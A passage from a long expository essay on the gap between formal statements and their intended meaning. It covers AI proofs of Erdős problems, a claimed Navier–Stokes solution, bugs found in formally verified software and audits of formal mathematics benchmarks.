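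- 137 answers were fundamentally flawed;
- 50 were technically valid but did not address what Erdős meant;
- 13 were valid and addressed the intended problem.

About four out of five valid answers therefore solved the wrong problem. In most of these 50 cases, Aletheia had misread a technical term because nobody had told it which conventions the site used. "Completeness", for example, has a strong and a weak sense. In other cases the problem statement itself was wrong, because the website or Erdős had left something out or copied it incorrectly. The longest and hardest part of the project was finding out whether the valid solutions were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended problem.

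Problem 75 shows how hard such an error can be to notice. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its points so that no line joins two of the same colour. Erdős asked for a graph whose chromatic number is ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, but whose finite parts all contain large sets of points with no lines between them. Aletheia showed that such a graph exists by applying a theorem from 2020.

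The solution was correct and not trivial, but outside experts then told the team that the problem it had solved was not the intended one. Erdős had meant to ask for a graph that also has only ℵ₁ points. The website had accurately copied his wording from a paper in which he left out this condition, though he had stated the problem correctly in two others. Another of the company's models solved a stronger variant of the problem by building a graph with more than ℵ₁ points, which the condition would have excluded.

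Feng and colleagues conclude that formal verification cannot help with this kind of difficulty. In both problems, a formalizer who followed the listed wording exactly would have produced a statement with the same flaw.

Mathematicians worked on the statement of problem 728, which asks when some factorials divide others, as well as on the proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes it as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system on its own. Kevin Barreto operated the system, which combined OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro with Aristotle and produced a Lean proof. Tao describes the outcome more carefully. He writes that the system had some feedback after a first attempt, and that it solved the problem "in the spirit of the problem" as the website's community had reconstructed it, so it was the community that judged what Erdős meant.

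*Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a website that collects attempts at Erdős problems, uses the label "technicality" for a solution that formally addresses the statement but not the intended problem.

Tao's record also gives counts of solutions. Scientific American reports that between October 2025 and early 2026, AI tools helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column, mostly by finding solutions that were already published. *Erdős problems in the AI era* reports that on 17 October 2026 the database that Bloom and Tao maintain held 1,221 problems, of which 576 were resolved and 318 had a solution in Lean. None of these figures measures the share of problems whose wording misses the intent.

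### Why proofs favour faulty statements

The proofs an AI system produces are a biased sample for estimating that share. The system proves the statements it can, and a statement with a missing condition is often much easier to prove than the real problem.

As a hypothetical example of how large the effect can be, suppose a library contains 10,000 formal statements of open problems, 2% of which are wrong. A solver can prove half of the wrong statements but only 0.1% of the faithful ones, since those are real open problems. A later solver can prove half of the faithful ones too.

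| | Early solver | Later solver |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements in the library | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong statements proved | 100 | 100 |
| Faithful statements in the library | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Faithful statements proved | about 10 | 4,900 |
| Share of proofs that are of wrong statements | about 91% | 2% |

The library is the same in both columns. Someone who looked only at the early solver's proofs might think that formal statements are nearly always wrong, and someone who looked at the later solver's might think that the statements had greatly improved. If w is the share of wrong statements, p the chance that the solver proves a wrong one and q the chance that it proves a faithful one, then the share of proofs that are of wrong statements is

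wp / (wp + (1 − w)q).

This equals w only when p and q are equal, that is, when the solver finds wrong and faithful statements equally easy.

Aletheia's results show the same pattern. The agent gave a valid answer to the wrong question on only 50 of the 700 problems (7%), but these made up 79% of its valid answers because it could solve so few of the correctly interpreted problems.

The share falls quickly as solvers improve. A solver that proved a quarter of the faithful statements in the invented library would produce 2,450 proofs of them, and the 100 wrong statements would make up about 4% of all its proofs. A new Lean proof of an open problem therefore becomes less suspicious as solvers get better at real open problems, even if nobody corrects any statements. Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress, has selected 68 Lean conjectures based on Erdős's problems, each of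 which would merit a paper in a high-level journal if solved. If the statements on such a fixed list are faithful, the fraction that a solver proves is an estimate of q for hard problems.

The calculation supports Buzzard's reaction for a reader who hears of one proof. When a system that usually fails on hard problems suddenly solves one, especially with a short argument, a faulty statement is a likely explanation. In the early solver's library, a proof raises the probability that the statement is wrong from 2% to 91%.

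Case reports are good evidence that valid proofs of unintended statements occur, and they show how people discover them. For problems 124 and 75, somebody who knew the literature compared the wording with an older source after a proof had appeared. But this also means that a wrong statement attracts little attention until somebody proves it. In the invented library, the 100 wrong statements that remain unproved would still be there after people had repaired all the others.

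The reports also don't show how often the gap occurs. Companies announce successes but seldom publish the full list of what their systems attempted. Feng and colleagues are an exception. On Tao's advice, they prominently reported how many of Aletheia's answers had failed. In the discussion of problem 124, Joseph Myers had suggested running an AI system on everything in Google DeepMind's library as of a given date, then reporting every success, every failure and every statement that the system exposed as wrong. This would show how many attempts were made, but it would still miss wrong statements that the system could not prove or disprove. To estimate how many there are, somebody has to read statements chosen without regard to whether anyone has proved them.

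### Navier–Stokes: the official text

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, reports that an internal system solved one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. About 10,000 AI agents worked simultaneously on the successful attempt. They found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, then spent 17 hours writing and checking a Lean version.

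Here, "the Navier–Stokes problem" can mean the formal statement in OpenAI's Lean code, the Clay Institute's official text, or the question that many mathematicians have in mind when they use the name.

Charles Fefferman, a mathematician at Princeton, wrote the official text. The equations in Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, describe an incompressible fluid that fills all of space:

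∂uᵢ/∂t + Σⱼ uⱼ ∂uᵢ/∂xⱼ = ν Δuᵢ − ∂p/∂xᵢ + fᵢ

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity, or internal friction, and f an outside force such as gravity. A second equation, div u = 0, means that the fluid cannot be compressed. The question is whether a motion that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or whether the speed can grow without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians call the second outcome a singularity or blowup.

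The official text offers four statements, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution.

| | Setting | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of space | None | Every smooth start leads to a motion that stays smooth forever |
| B | A pattern that repeats in every direction | None | The same |
| C | All of space | Any smooth force within set limits | For some smooth start and some such force, no smooth motion lasts forever |
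| D | A pattern that repeats in every direction | Any smooth force within set limits | The same |

A and C could both be true. Perhaps a fluid with no external force always moves smoothly, while a suitable force can make it blow up. A blowup without any force would refute A and prove C, since zero is a smooth force, but a blowup with a nonzero force would prove only C.

OpenAI assigned A and B to one set of agents and C and D to another, and it claims to have proved C and D. In its solution, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches out while its speed grows without limit. Without the force, the fluid in this example would stay at rest, so the result leaves A and B open.

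The force must also keep acting until the blowup. If it stopped earlier, the fluid's state at that moment could serve as a new smooth starting point for what would be, more or less, a blowup without force.

### The question mathematicians care about

Fefferman accepts the result as a solution. "I was thrilled that the problem was solved," he said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the announcement a milestone but says only that a major open problem "may finally have been resolved".

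Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that the Clay problem is solved as written, but that many experts imagine it without the force. Most of them leave the term out when they write the equations because they assume it doesn't affect whether a blowup occurs. The new method depends on the force, and it isn't clear that anyone can extend it to the unforced case. Some mathematicians may therefore say that the problem remains unsolved, or that OpenAI used a loophole. The article doesn't name anyone who says so.

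There are good reasons not to call the force a loophole. The official equations include a force, and C and D expressly allow it. Fefferman also restricted it, since a sufficiently violent force could obviously make solutions break down. Quanta Magazine explains that two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already produced blowups by adding infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow. The combined force in their examples was too irregular to satisfy the official conditions, and the remaining difficulty was making it smooth. In OpenAI's solution, the large terms in the equation cancel so precisely that the force remains smooth while the speed becomes infinite. OpenAI argues on this basis that the fluid's own motion causes the breakdown.

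A supporter of the unforced question could use an argument from Fefferman. He told Quanta Magazine that the official problem has no walls because, with a boundary, a singularity may come from the fluid's interaction with it, whereas without one "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". The same reasoning applies to an outside force, even a smooth one, because the fluid in this example would do nothing without it.

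OpenAI itself treats the difference as important in a related case. Its agents also produced a blowup for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge had announced such a result the night before. OpenAI recognizes their priority for the Euler equations with a force and describes its own result, without a force, as a different one. (Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted the pair's approach after hearing of their progress, while OpenAI says that rumours prompted its effort but that it saw none of their work before they published it.)

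The dispute differs from the one over problem 124 because Fefferman, who wrote the official text, is alive and has given his opinion. His view carries great weight on what the text requires, but it can't settle what other mathematicians want to know. People who disagree about whether the whole problem is solved may still agree on every mathematical fact. It seems most accurate to say that OpenAI has claimed a solution to the official problem and that whether an unforced fluid can blow up is still an open question.

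### The Lean statement and the state of the claim

All of this assumes that OpenAI's Lean theorem matches C and D. Quanta Magazine notes that humans still have to check this kind of match, but neither its report nor OpenAI's announcement names anyone who has compared the Lean file with Fefferman's text. Comparator, the tool that matched Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, could help only after people agreed on a trusted Lean version of C and D.

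Someone making the comparison would have to check for two opposite errors. C says that no smooth motion of a certain kind exists, so the theorem is easier to prove if the definition of "solution" is too strict. If that definition contained two contradictory conditions, nothing would satisfy it and the theorem would be trivial. The definition of an allowed force could instead be too loose and admit the irregular forces of the earlier results.

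Junk values matter here too, because Mathlib sets a function's derivative to 0 wherever the derivative doesn't exist. The formal statement has to require smoothness separately, or a function could satisfy an equation about derivatives at points where it has none. The reader should also check that, besides describing one motion that blows up, the theorem rules out every other smooth motion with the same start and force.

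OpenAI has made these checks possible by publishing the paper and the Lean code, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported the day after the announcement. The Clay Institute and the field must decide whether the result meets the prize criteria. The institute's two-year waiting period rules out an award before the autumn of 2028. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

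## Observation of verified software: where the errors were found

Checking the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes problem against Fefferman's text means comparing two descriptions of the same mathematics. Most software, however, has to affect something outside itself, such as by stopping an aircraft or keeping copies of data on several computers in agreement. A specification covers only the signals a program receives and sends, so whether the program does what people want depends on facts about the world, as it did with the radar at Thule.

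### World, specification and requirement

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave this relation a precise form in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). They distinguish three descriptions:

- the requirement R describes what people want to be true in the world;
- the specification S describes what the machine must do;
- the domain knowledge W describes what is true of the world whatever the machine does.

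The machine's designers have finished their work on the requirements when W and S together entail R:

W, S ⊢ R

Zave writes that, for requirements, the environment "is the only thing". R and W are only about the environment, and S concerns only the events at its border with the machine. Jackson and Zave (1995) had already defined a specification as a description that mentions only events the machine shares with its environment, constrains only events the machine controls, and can be satisfied without information about future events.

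Their example is a coin-operated turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The zoo requires that the number of people who enter never exceed the number of coins paid (R). The machine can't detect entries, but it can detect a coin in the slot and a push on the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. So the specification requires the machine to keep the barrier locked whenever there have been as many pushes as coins (S). The domain knowledge is that nobody can push a locked barrier and that nobody can enter without pushing it (W). Then entries never exceed pushes, pushes never exceed coins, and R follows. W also needs a clause about speed, because the machine must have time to lock the barrier before the next visitor reaches it.

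A proof assistant can check this derivation, but it can't check whether a child can crawl under the barrier or what the word "coin" refers to. Zave and Jackson connect such terms to the world by *designations*. University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page based on the 1997 paper, defines a designation as "an informal description of the meaning of an atomic formal term". The designation of a coin event might be that a valid coin enters the slot. If the slot also accepts metal discs of the same size, the machine will count events that the zoo would not.

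In the correspondence judgment for software, somebody has to judge whether R is what people want, whether W is true, and whether the designations refer to the right things.

### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway at Warsaw in heavy rain and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. The aircraft's software did what its designers had specified, so the accident illustrates the gap between a specification and the world, though no formal proof was at issue.

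After landing, an airliner slows down with wheel brakes, with thrust reversers on the engines, and with ground spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift and so press the wheels onto the runway. Spoilers or reversers that opened fully in the air could cause a crash. The designers therefore wanted them to work when the aircraft was on the ground and at no other time. But software has no direct way to observe that an aircraft is on the ground. According to Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the A320 used these signals instead:

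| Device | Condition for it to work once the pilot has selected it |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | The shock absorbers of both main landing gears are compressed, each by a load of at least 6,300 kg, or the wheels on both gears are turning faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | The shock absorbers of both main landing gears are compressed |

The crew had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change of wind, and approached about 20 knots faster than usual, as their manual recommended. The tailwind at touchdown was 18 knots, although the limit for the aircraft was 10. To counter a crosswind the pilot banked to the right, and the right landing gear touched the runway 770 metres from its start. The left gear did not touch down properly until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then neither condition in the table held, so the spoilers and reversers stayed shut, and the crew could not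 override the software. The wheel brakes, which depended on wheel speed, began to work about four seconds after that. The aircraft ran off the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots. The investigators calculated that it would have needed about 310 metres more to stop.

This design relies on two claims about the domain. The first is that if the signals are present, the aircraft is on the ground. This protects against spoilers opening in flight, and nothing at Warsaw contradicted it. The second is that the signals will be present almost as soon as the aircraft is on the ground, which was false for nine seconds at Warsaw. A formal proof that W and S entail R would have been valid, but the aircraft would still have run off the runway.

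The fault could also lie in the designation of "on the ground". Everybody agrees on what the phrase means in an ordinary landing, but it has no settled meaning when one wheel is rolling and the other is just above the runway. The crew wrongly believed that both gears had touched down.

The investigators attributed the delay to the uncompressed left shock absorber. The wet runway mattered mainly afterwards, when the tyres slid and braking became less effective. The investigators named the pilots' decisions as the main cause, in particular the decision to continue a landing that the crew could still have abandoned, and listed the aircraft's design among the factors that affected those decisions. They recommended that Airbus consider an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers. An override would have let the pilots at Warsaw act on their correct judgment that they needed to brake, even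 though they were mistaken about the left wheel.

### Three verified distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) studied where errors lie in formally verified software in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They spent more than eight months looking for errors in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each prototype runs on several computers at once and keeps their data consistent even if messages arrive late or a computer fails.

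The team read the code and the specifications. They ran the systems while a testing program duplicated and reordered messages, interrupted writes to disk and produced spurious errors. They also checked whether a bug in one system, or in similar unverified software, occurred in the others, and they reported what they found to the developers. They counted 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
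|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Verified protocols | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The *shim layer* is the code that connects the verified part of a system to the network, the disk and the operating system. It is typically a few hundred lines long.

The bug in IronFleet's specification concerned repeated requests. If a client sends a request to add 1 to a counter and gets no reply, it sends the request again, and the server should still add 1 only once. IronFleet's server did this correctly, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program so that it no longer detected repeats, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers agreed that the specification left this out but did not consider it a bug. They had set out to prove linearizability,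 a standard consistency property, which in their understanding doesn't include handling each request exactly once. They added a comment to the code.

Chapar's error was in a test program. In the program, one user uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded". The program was supposed to check that a second user who sees the post can also see the photo. Instead, it checked that the post was not empty, and it ran this check only if the post read "Uploaded". The check could therefore never fail, so it established nothing about the photo.

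Neither of these errors made a server give a wrong answer. Fonseca and colleagues explain that a verified component can fail only if it contains a programming error and a gap in the specification or the tools lets that error through. IronFleet had such a gap, but its code did not contain the error. This protection comes from programmers who try to write what people want and treat the specification as a second check. An AI system that wrote code only to satisfy IronFleet's specification would have had no reason to make the server recognise repeated requests.

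The bugs in the shim layer did more damage, and nine of the eleven could make servers crash or hang. Verdi's server treated the result of one operating system call as a client's whole request, though the call may return only part of it. The same server erased its old saved copy of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between could lose both. Chapar's proof relied on a network that delivers every message exactly once, but its servers sent messages by a method that can drop or duplicate them. A duplicated message could overwrite a newer value with an old one, so that a user saw a reply but not the message it answered.

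The study's best evidence for verification is that the team found no protocol bugs in the verified systems. They looked for such bugs specifically, and these protocols are notoriously hard to program. They also sampled 555 bugs that users and developers had reported over one year for four unverified systems. Twelve were protocol bugs, and each of the four systems had at least one of them.

Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the counts directly, because the unverified systems had many more features, far more users and bigger teams. Jones (2017) raised a different objection in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list. He wanted a comparison with systems developed using other techniques, and asked which technique produces the most reliable software for a given amount of resources. Fonseca and colleagues'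 study can't settle that question because it did not measure the resources used. It supports the narrower conclusion that the verified parts were remarkably free of the errors that verification was meant to exclude.

### Compilers and a compression program

Fonseca and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of this kind. In it, Yang and colleagues (2011) tested 11 compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. They generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. If two results differed, at least one compiler was wrong, so the researchers didn't need to know the right answer in advance. They found more than 325 bugs, including 11 in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning.

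In 2026 a blogger tried something similar on a program that AI agents had written and verified. In a presentation, Lean (2026) announced that a general-purpose AI system had converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean, and that the new version had passed the library's tests and had a proof of correctness. One of the main theorems about this program, lean-zip, says in effect that

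decompress(compress(data)) = data

for any data smaller than one gigabyte. A later version lets the user set the limit.

On its own, this theorem is a weak specification. A "compressor" that returns its input unchanged satisfies it, as long as the decompressor does the same. The theorem also doesn't cover files that lean-zip's compressor did not produce, such as those an attacker has constructed. Other proofs cover parts of the compression method, and the tests would have exposed a compressor that did nothing.

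kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* is a first-hand account of the experiment. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early, and told Claude to look for vulnerabilities. Claude ran 16 testing programs in parallel for about 19 hours. They fed lean-zip malformed and unusual input 105,823,818 times and found two bugs.

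One error was in the archive-reading code, which had no theorems. An archive records how much data it contains, and the program tried to reserve that much memory without checking that figure against the size of the file. A 156-byte archive with a recorded data size of several exabytes made it crash.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, with the extra bytes for bookkeeping. A 64-bit computer counts only up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 and then starts again at zero. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and then copied the file's contents into them, however long the file was. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to the one of 11 April 2026.

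Claude found no memory errors in the verified code. This is largely due to Lean's design, which rules out most such errors even in programs without proofs. Claude, which had not seen the theorems, attributed the result to Lean's type system. The theorem covers whether the program's output is correct, and tests that look for crashes reveal little about that.

The experiment reminded the blogger of CompCert, where Yang and colleagues had found bugs in the unverified front end, which reads the source code, but none in the verified optimisation passes. At least one of CompCert's problems came instead from its formal model of the PowerPC processor, which set no limit on a number that must fit in 16 bits in the real instruction. CompCert's proof was valid for the processor in the model, but the assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the resulting code.

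### A Wi-Fi proof and a kernel's list of assumptions

Something similar happened with Wi-Fi. When a device joins a protected network, it and the access point exchange messages, called a handshake, to agree on an encryption key. Researchers had proved the handshake secure. In 2017 other researchers showed that a nearby attacker could make a device install the same key a second time. This reset a counter that must never repeat while a key is in use, and in some cases the attacker could then decrypt messages. The attack did not contradict the proof, because the attacker never learned the key, but the proof's model did not describe when a device installs the key.

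Readers of a proof can look for such omissions more easily if it comes with a list of its assumptions. The project that maintains seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a proof that its C code follows its specification, publishes such a list on its website. Among other things, the proof assumes that the hardware works as the model describes, that the kernel's start-up code and its few pieces of assembly code are correct, that the kernel manages the processor's caches properly, and that devices able to write directly to memory do not interfere. A further proof, of confidentiality, does not cover leaks through timing. The details depend on the processor and the version of the proof.

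The list lets different people judge the assumptions they know about, though it doesn't show that the assumptions are true. A hardware engineer who has never read a formal proof may know whether a particular network card can write to the kernel's memory.

### Four groups of error

The errors in these cases fall into four groups. The last column sorts the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found.

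| Group | Examples | Bugs out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong specification: it omits or misstates something that people want | IronFleet's repeated requests; Chapar's check of the photo | 2 |
| Wrong assumption about the environment: W is false | Landing on one wheel at Warsaw; reinstalled Wi-Fi keys; lost and duplicated messages in Chapar | 3 |
| Unverified code: a part that the proof doesn't cover does its job badly | Verdi's saved data; lean-zip's archive reader; Lean's runtime | 8 |
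| Faulty checker: the verification tools fail or accept what they should reject | IronFleet's build tool | 3 |

Only the first two groups are failures of correspondence. For the other two, engineers can verify or test more of the code, or repair the checker.

The boundary between the second group and the third is hard to draw. In the table, a bug counts as a wrong assumption if the formal model ignored something that real networks or computers do. Besides the two bugs from lost and duplicated messages, this group includes a bug in Verdi, where a verified function could run out of memory because the proof did not consider memory limits. But one could fairly argue that Chapar's theorem holds under its stated conditions, and that the code should have used a more reliable way to send messages. In all 11 shim-layer bugs, the shim layer did not behave as the proof of the verified part assumed.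 The number of correspondence failures among the 16 bugs is therefore 13 if all 11 count as false assumptions, and two if all 11 count as coding errors.

The three bugs in IronFleet's tools show how a checker can fail without any mistake in its logic. The package contained a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed. The build tool read only the first message in the verification software's output, which mentioned no errors, and missed the later one about the crash. It therefore reported that the program was verified, and it would have done so for any program, including one that asserted "false". The third bug made the verifier report that it had found no errors when a user interrupted a run.

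*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a more recent example, a bug in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. The bug made Lean's editor show check marks beside a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem a few lines long, whereas Anthropic's genuine formalization has 13 million lines. For anyone who wants to recheck a proof, the Lean project lists several independent checkers and hosts a website where people can submit more.

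These counts show where people found errors, not how often specifications are wrong. Nobody counted the correct clauses in the three specifications. Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on source code and specifications, and caution that they may have missed errors elsewhere in the trusted base. An omission in a specification is also harder to find than a crash, because the investigator has to think of what should be there. Fonseca and colleagues admit that IronFleet's omission was not obvious to them at first.

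### Checks that expose a bad specification

Several checks can expose a faulty specification before anyone relies on it. A *vacuity check* looks for statements that are true only because the situation they describe never arises. The claim that a server answers every request is true of a server that can never receive one, much as the Lean theorem about a prime equal to 4 was true. Finding one case that meets all the assumptions shows that they don't contradict each other. Changing the thing a condition is supposed to constrain can show whether the condition has any effect. If someone had replaced the photo in Chapar's test with an empty file, the test would still have passed, revealing that it didn't examine the photo.

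A statement can pass such checks and still be wrong. The assumption that nobody enters the zoo without pushing the barrier is consistent and affects the proof, but it is false if a child can crawl underneath. The sorting specification that requires only ascending order also passes, because many programs violate it.

*Mutation* means making small changes and checking whether verification still succeeds. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that changes parts of a program's conditions, blocks updates to stored data or removes whole statements, and then runs the verifier again. If the altered program still passes, the specification doesn't require the behavior that the change removed. In three IronFleet functions, the tool took an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts, respectively, to find changes that switched off the recognition of repeated requests. Developers had to specify which functions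 to alter, and the tool chose changes at random, so searching a large program could require a lot of computation.

Many changes that survive are harmless, since a program may do things that nobody needs to guarantee, such as keeping a log. A person has to decide whether each one matters. The method also finds an omission from the specification only when the program already does what the specification left out. If the clinic's sorting program happens to keep patients with the same date in alphabetical order, a change that scrambles them will survive, and somebody may notice that the specification never mentioned their order. The method would miss this omission if the program already scrambled them.

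Engineers can also mutate the specification and look for cases where the old and new versions disagree. Replacing "both" with "either" in the A320's condition for the thrust reversers would have revealed the case of a landing on one wheel, because the two versions differ only when one shock absorber is compressed and the other is not. Deciding what the software should do in that case would still have required knowledge of how aircraft behave, since opening the reversers while the aircraft is banking has its own dangers. Before the accident, an engineer would also have had to recognise this mutation as important among the thousands that a real specification allows.

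A third check, like the one Bernot recommended, is to prove consequences of the specification. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single request to the counter could leave it in any state. Anyone who has used a counter can see that this is wrong, even if they can't read the specification. The researchers recommend that people who did not write the specification devise such tests.

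None of these methods shows whether W is true. To find out, engineers have to observe the environment or imitate it. The team's network and disk tests imitated it by producing duplicated messages and incomplete writes, which the operating system's rules permit but which rarely occur in ordinary tests. Together with the team's other tests, they formed a toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. The team designed the toolkit after finding those bugs, so the figure does not show how well it would do on a new system. One of the three bugs it misses is Chapar's check of the photo.

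## Audits of formal statements and tests of automated judges

Some collections of mathematics problems pair each problem in English with a formal statement. Researchers compile them as benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Experts can check every pair in a collection and measure how often the formal statement is wrong, a rate that the studies of verified software did not measure.

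### Statements that people had already accepted

miniF2F contains 488 problems from textbooks and from competitions up to the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared the English and Lean versions of all 488 by hand and found discrepancies in more than half. How many of these count as errors depends on how strict the reader is:

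| What counts as an error | Problems | Share of 488 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can prove the formal statement as written | 16 | 3% |
| Also: the formal statement changes the goal drastically and makes it easier | 97 | 20% |
| Also: milder simplifications | 185 | 38% |
| Any discrepancy, including faults in the English text | more than 244 | more than 50% |

The second and third rows assume that no problem belongs to two groups. Simplified statements typically left out part of the problem, set an easier goal, added a helpful assumption or used the wrong kind of number. For example, one problem asks for x when √(x + √(x + √(x + …))) equals 9. The Lean theorem's conclusion was only that 9 = √(x + 9), a step towards the answer, x = 72.

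Some errors are almost impossible to see. Another problem says: let r be a real number such that r^(1/3) + 1/r^(1/3) = 3, and show that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. The Lean version was

`theorem algebra_5778 (r : ℝ) (h₀ : r ^ (1/3 : ℝ) + 1 / r ^ (1/3 : ℝ) = 3) : r ^ 3 + 1 / r ^ 3 = 5778`

This differs from the problem when r is negative, although it looks like an exact copy. In school mathematics, the cube root of −8 is −2. Mathlib defines powers of negative numbers through the complex numbers, which makes (−8)^(1/3) equal to 1, half the cube root of 8. If r is about −143.55, Mathlib's value for r^(1/3) is about 2.618, half the cube root of 143.55. Since 2.618 + 1/2.618 ≈ 3, r meets the assumption, but r³ + 1/r³ is about −2.96 million. The formal statement is therefore false, and Ospanov and colleagues proved in Lean that a negative r refutes it. Adding the assumption that r is not negative repairs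 it.

A second team found a lower error rate in the same collection. In *ReForm*, which introduces an autoformalization system of that name, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had experts in mathematics and Lean label existing formal statements. The experts found errors of meaning in 16.4% of miniF2F, or about 80 problems. This is close to the figure in the second row of the table, so the experts may have tolerated mild simplifications.

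They found errors in 38.5% of ProofNet, a collection of 371 undergraduate exercises. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues had already checked the Lean 4 versions in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (2024) and found mistakes in 118 entries, or 31.8%. Other researchers were using these statements to measure AI systems.

*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes an error in ProofNet. An exercise from a linear algebra textbook states a property of a vector space V without saying what kind of numbers V uses. Earlier in the book, the author allows both real and complex numbers. The Lean statement covered only the complex case, so a proof of it would leave out the real case. Someone who compared the Lean code with the exercise alone would have had no reason to object.

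Software can find some errors without reading the English. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five collections, about 10,000 entries in all. The checks look for faults such as possible division by zero, contradictory assumptions, and values that make a theorem false. They raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with a proof that the entry was defective. Neither number gives an error rate, because several versions contain the same problems and many warnings are harmless. Half of the 398 concern one collection, ProverBench, where the files declare axioms that a solver could simply cite.

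AI provers have exposed further errors in formal statements of Erdős's problems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention a missing hypothesis in problem 56 and a condition written as m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0 in problem 480. These errors came to light through attempts to prove the statements, so they don't give an error rate either.

The audits provide direct evidence that faulty statements can be easier to prove. In one half of miniF2F, Ospanov and colleagues marked 36 statements as drastically simplified. The prover Goedel-V2 proved 31 of them, but only 19 after the team restored the original difficulty. Other faults make statements harder to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 provably defective statements, and neither solved any. After repairs, one prover solved three and the other solved two.

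### Statements that AI systems write

Researchers often report how many of an AI system's formal statements *compile*. A statement compiles if Lean can read it and every operation applies to the right kind of object, much as an English sentence can be grammatical. It can still say the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues measured both properties for several systems, with the language model Qwen3-235B judging faithfulness:

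| Problems | Goedel-V1-32B-Workbook: compiles | Compiles and judged faithful | ReForm-32B: compiles | Compiles and judged faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (244 problems) | 95.1% | 47.1% | 97.1% | 91.4% |
| ProofNet (186) | 48.4% | 18.3% | 82.3% | 70.4% |
| Putnam competition (644) | 62.1% | 9.3% | 83.1% | 62.3% |
| AIME competition, 2025 (30) | 70.0% | 3.3% | 86.7% | 66.7% |

Both systems date from 2025. On the harder problems, the share of the older system's statements that compile is a nearly useless guide to how many are faithful. The newer system drafts, criticizes and revises a statement before answering, and the gap between the share that compiles and the share that is faithful is much smaller.

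The rates fall sharply on more advanced mathematics. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) collects about 52,000 theorems, definitions, proofs and exercises from 103 graduate textbooks. The best model tested on statements was a smaller version of ReForm. Only 19% of its statements compiled, and 9.8% both compiled and passed a faithfulness judge. The best result was 16.7% for definitions and 2.6% for about 700 items that build on especially long chains of earlier definitions. Patel and colleagues tested open models, which were not the strongest of 2026, and many of the textbooks' concepts may not be in Mathlib yet.

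*ShadowBench* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger systems on a harder task. An AI agent had to write both the formal statement and its proof for 178 problems at postgraduate or research level. The best agent, Claude Code with the model Opus 4.8 and a set of Lean tools, produced 110 theorems with proofs that Lean accepted (61.8% of the problems). Only 20 of them (11.2%) passed a strict test of whether they stated the intended theorem. Another 20 followed from the intended theorem but did not imply it, because they left out a conclusion or added an assumption. Five were too strong, and 65 failed the test in both directions.

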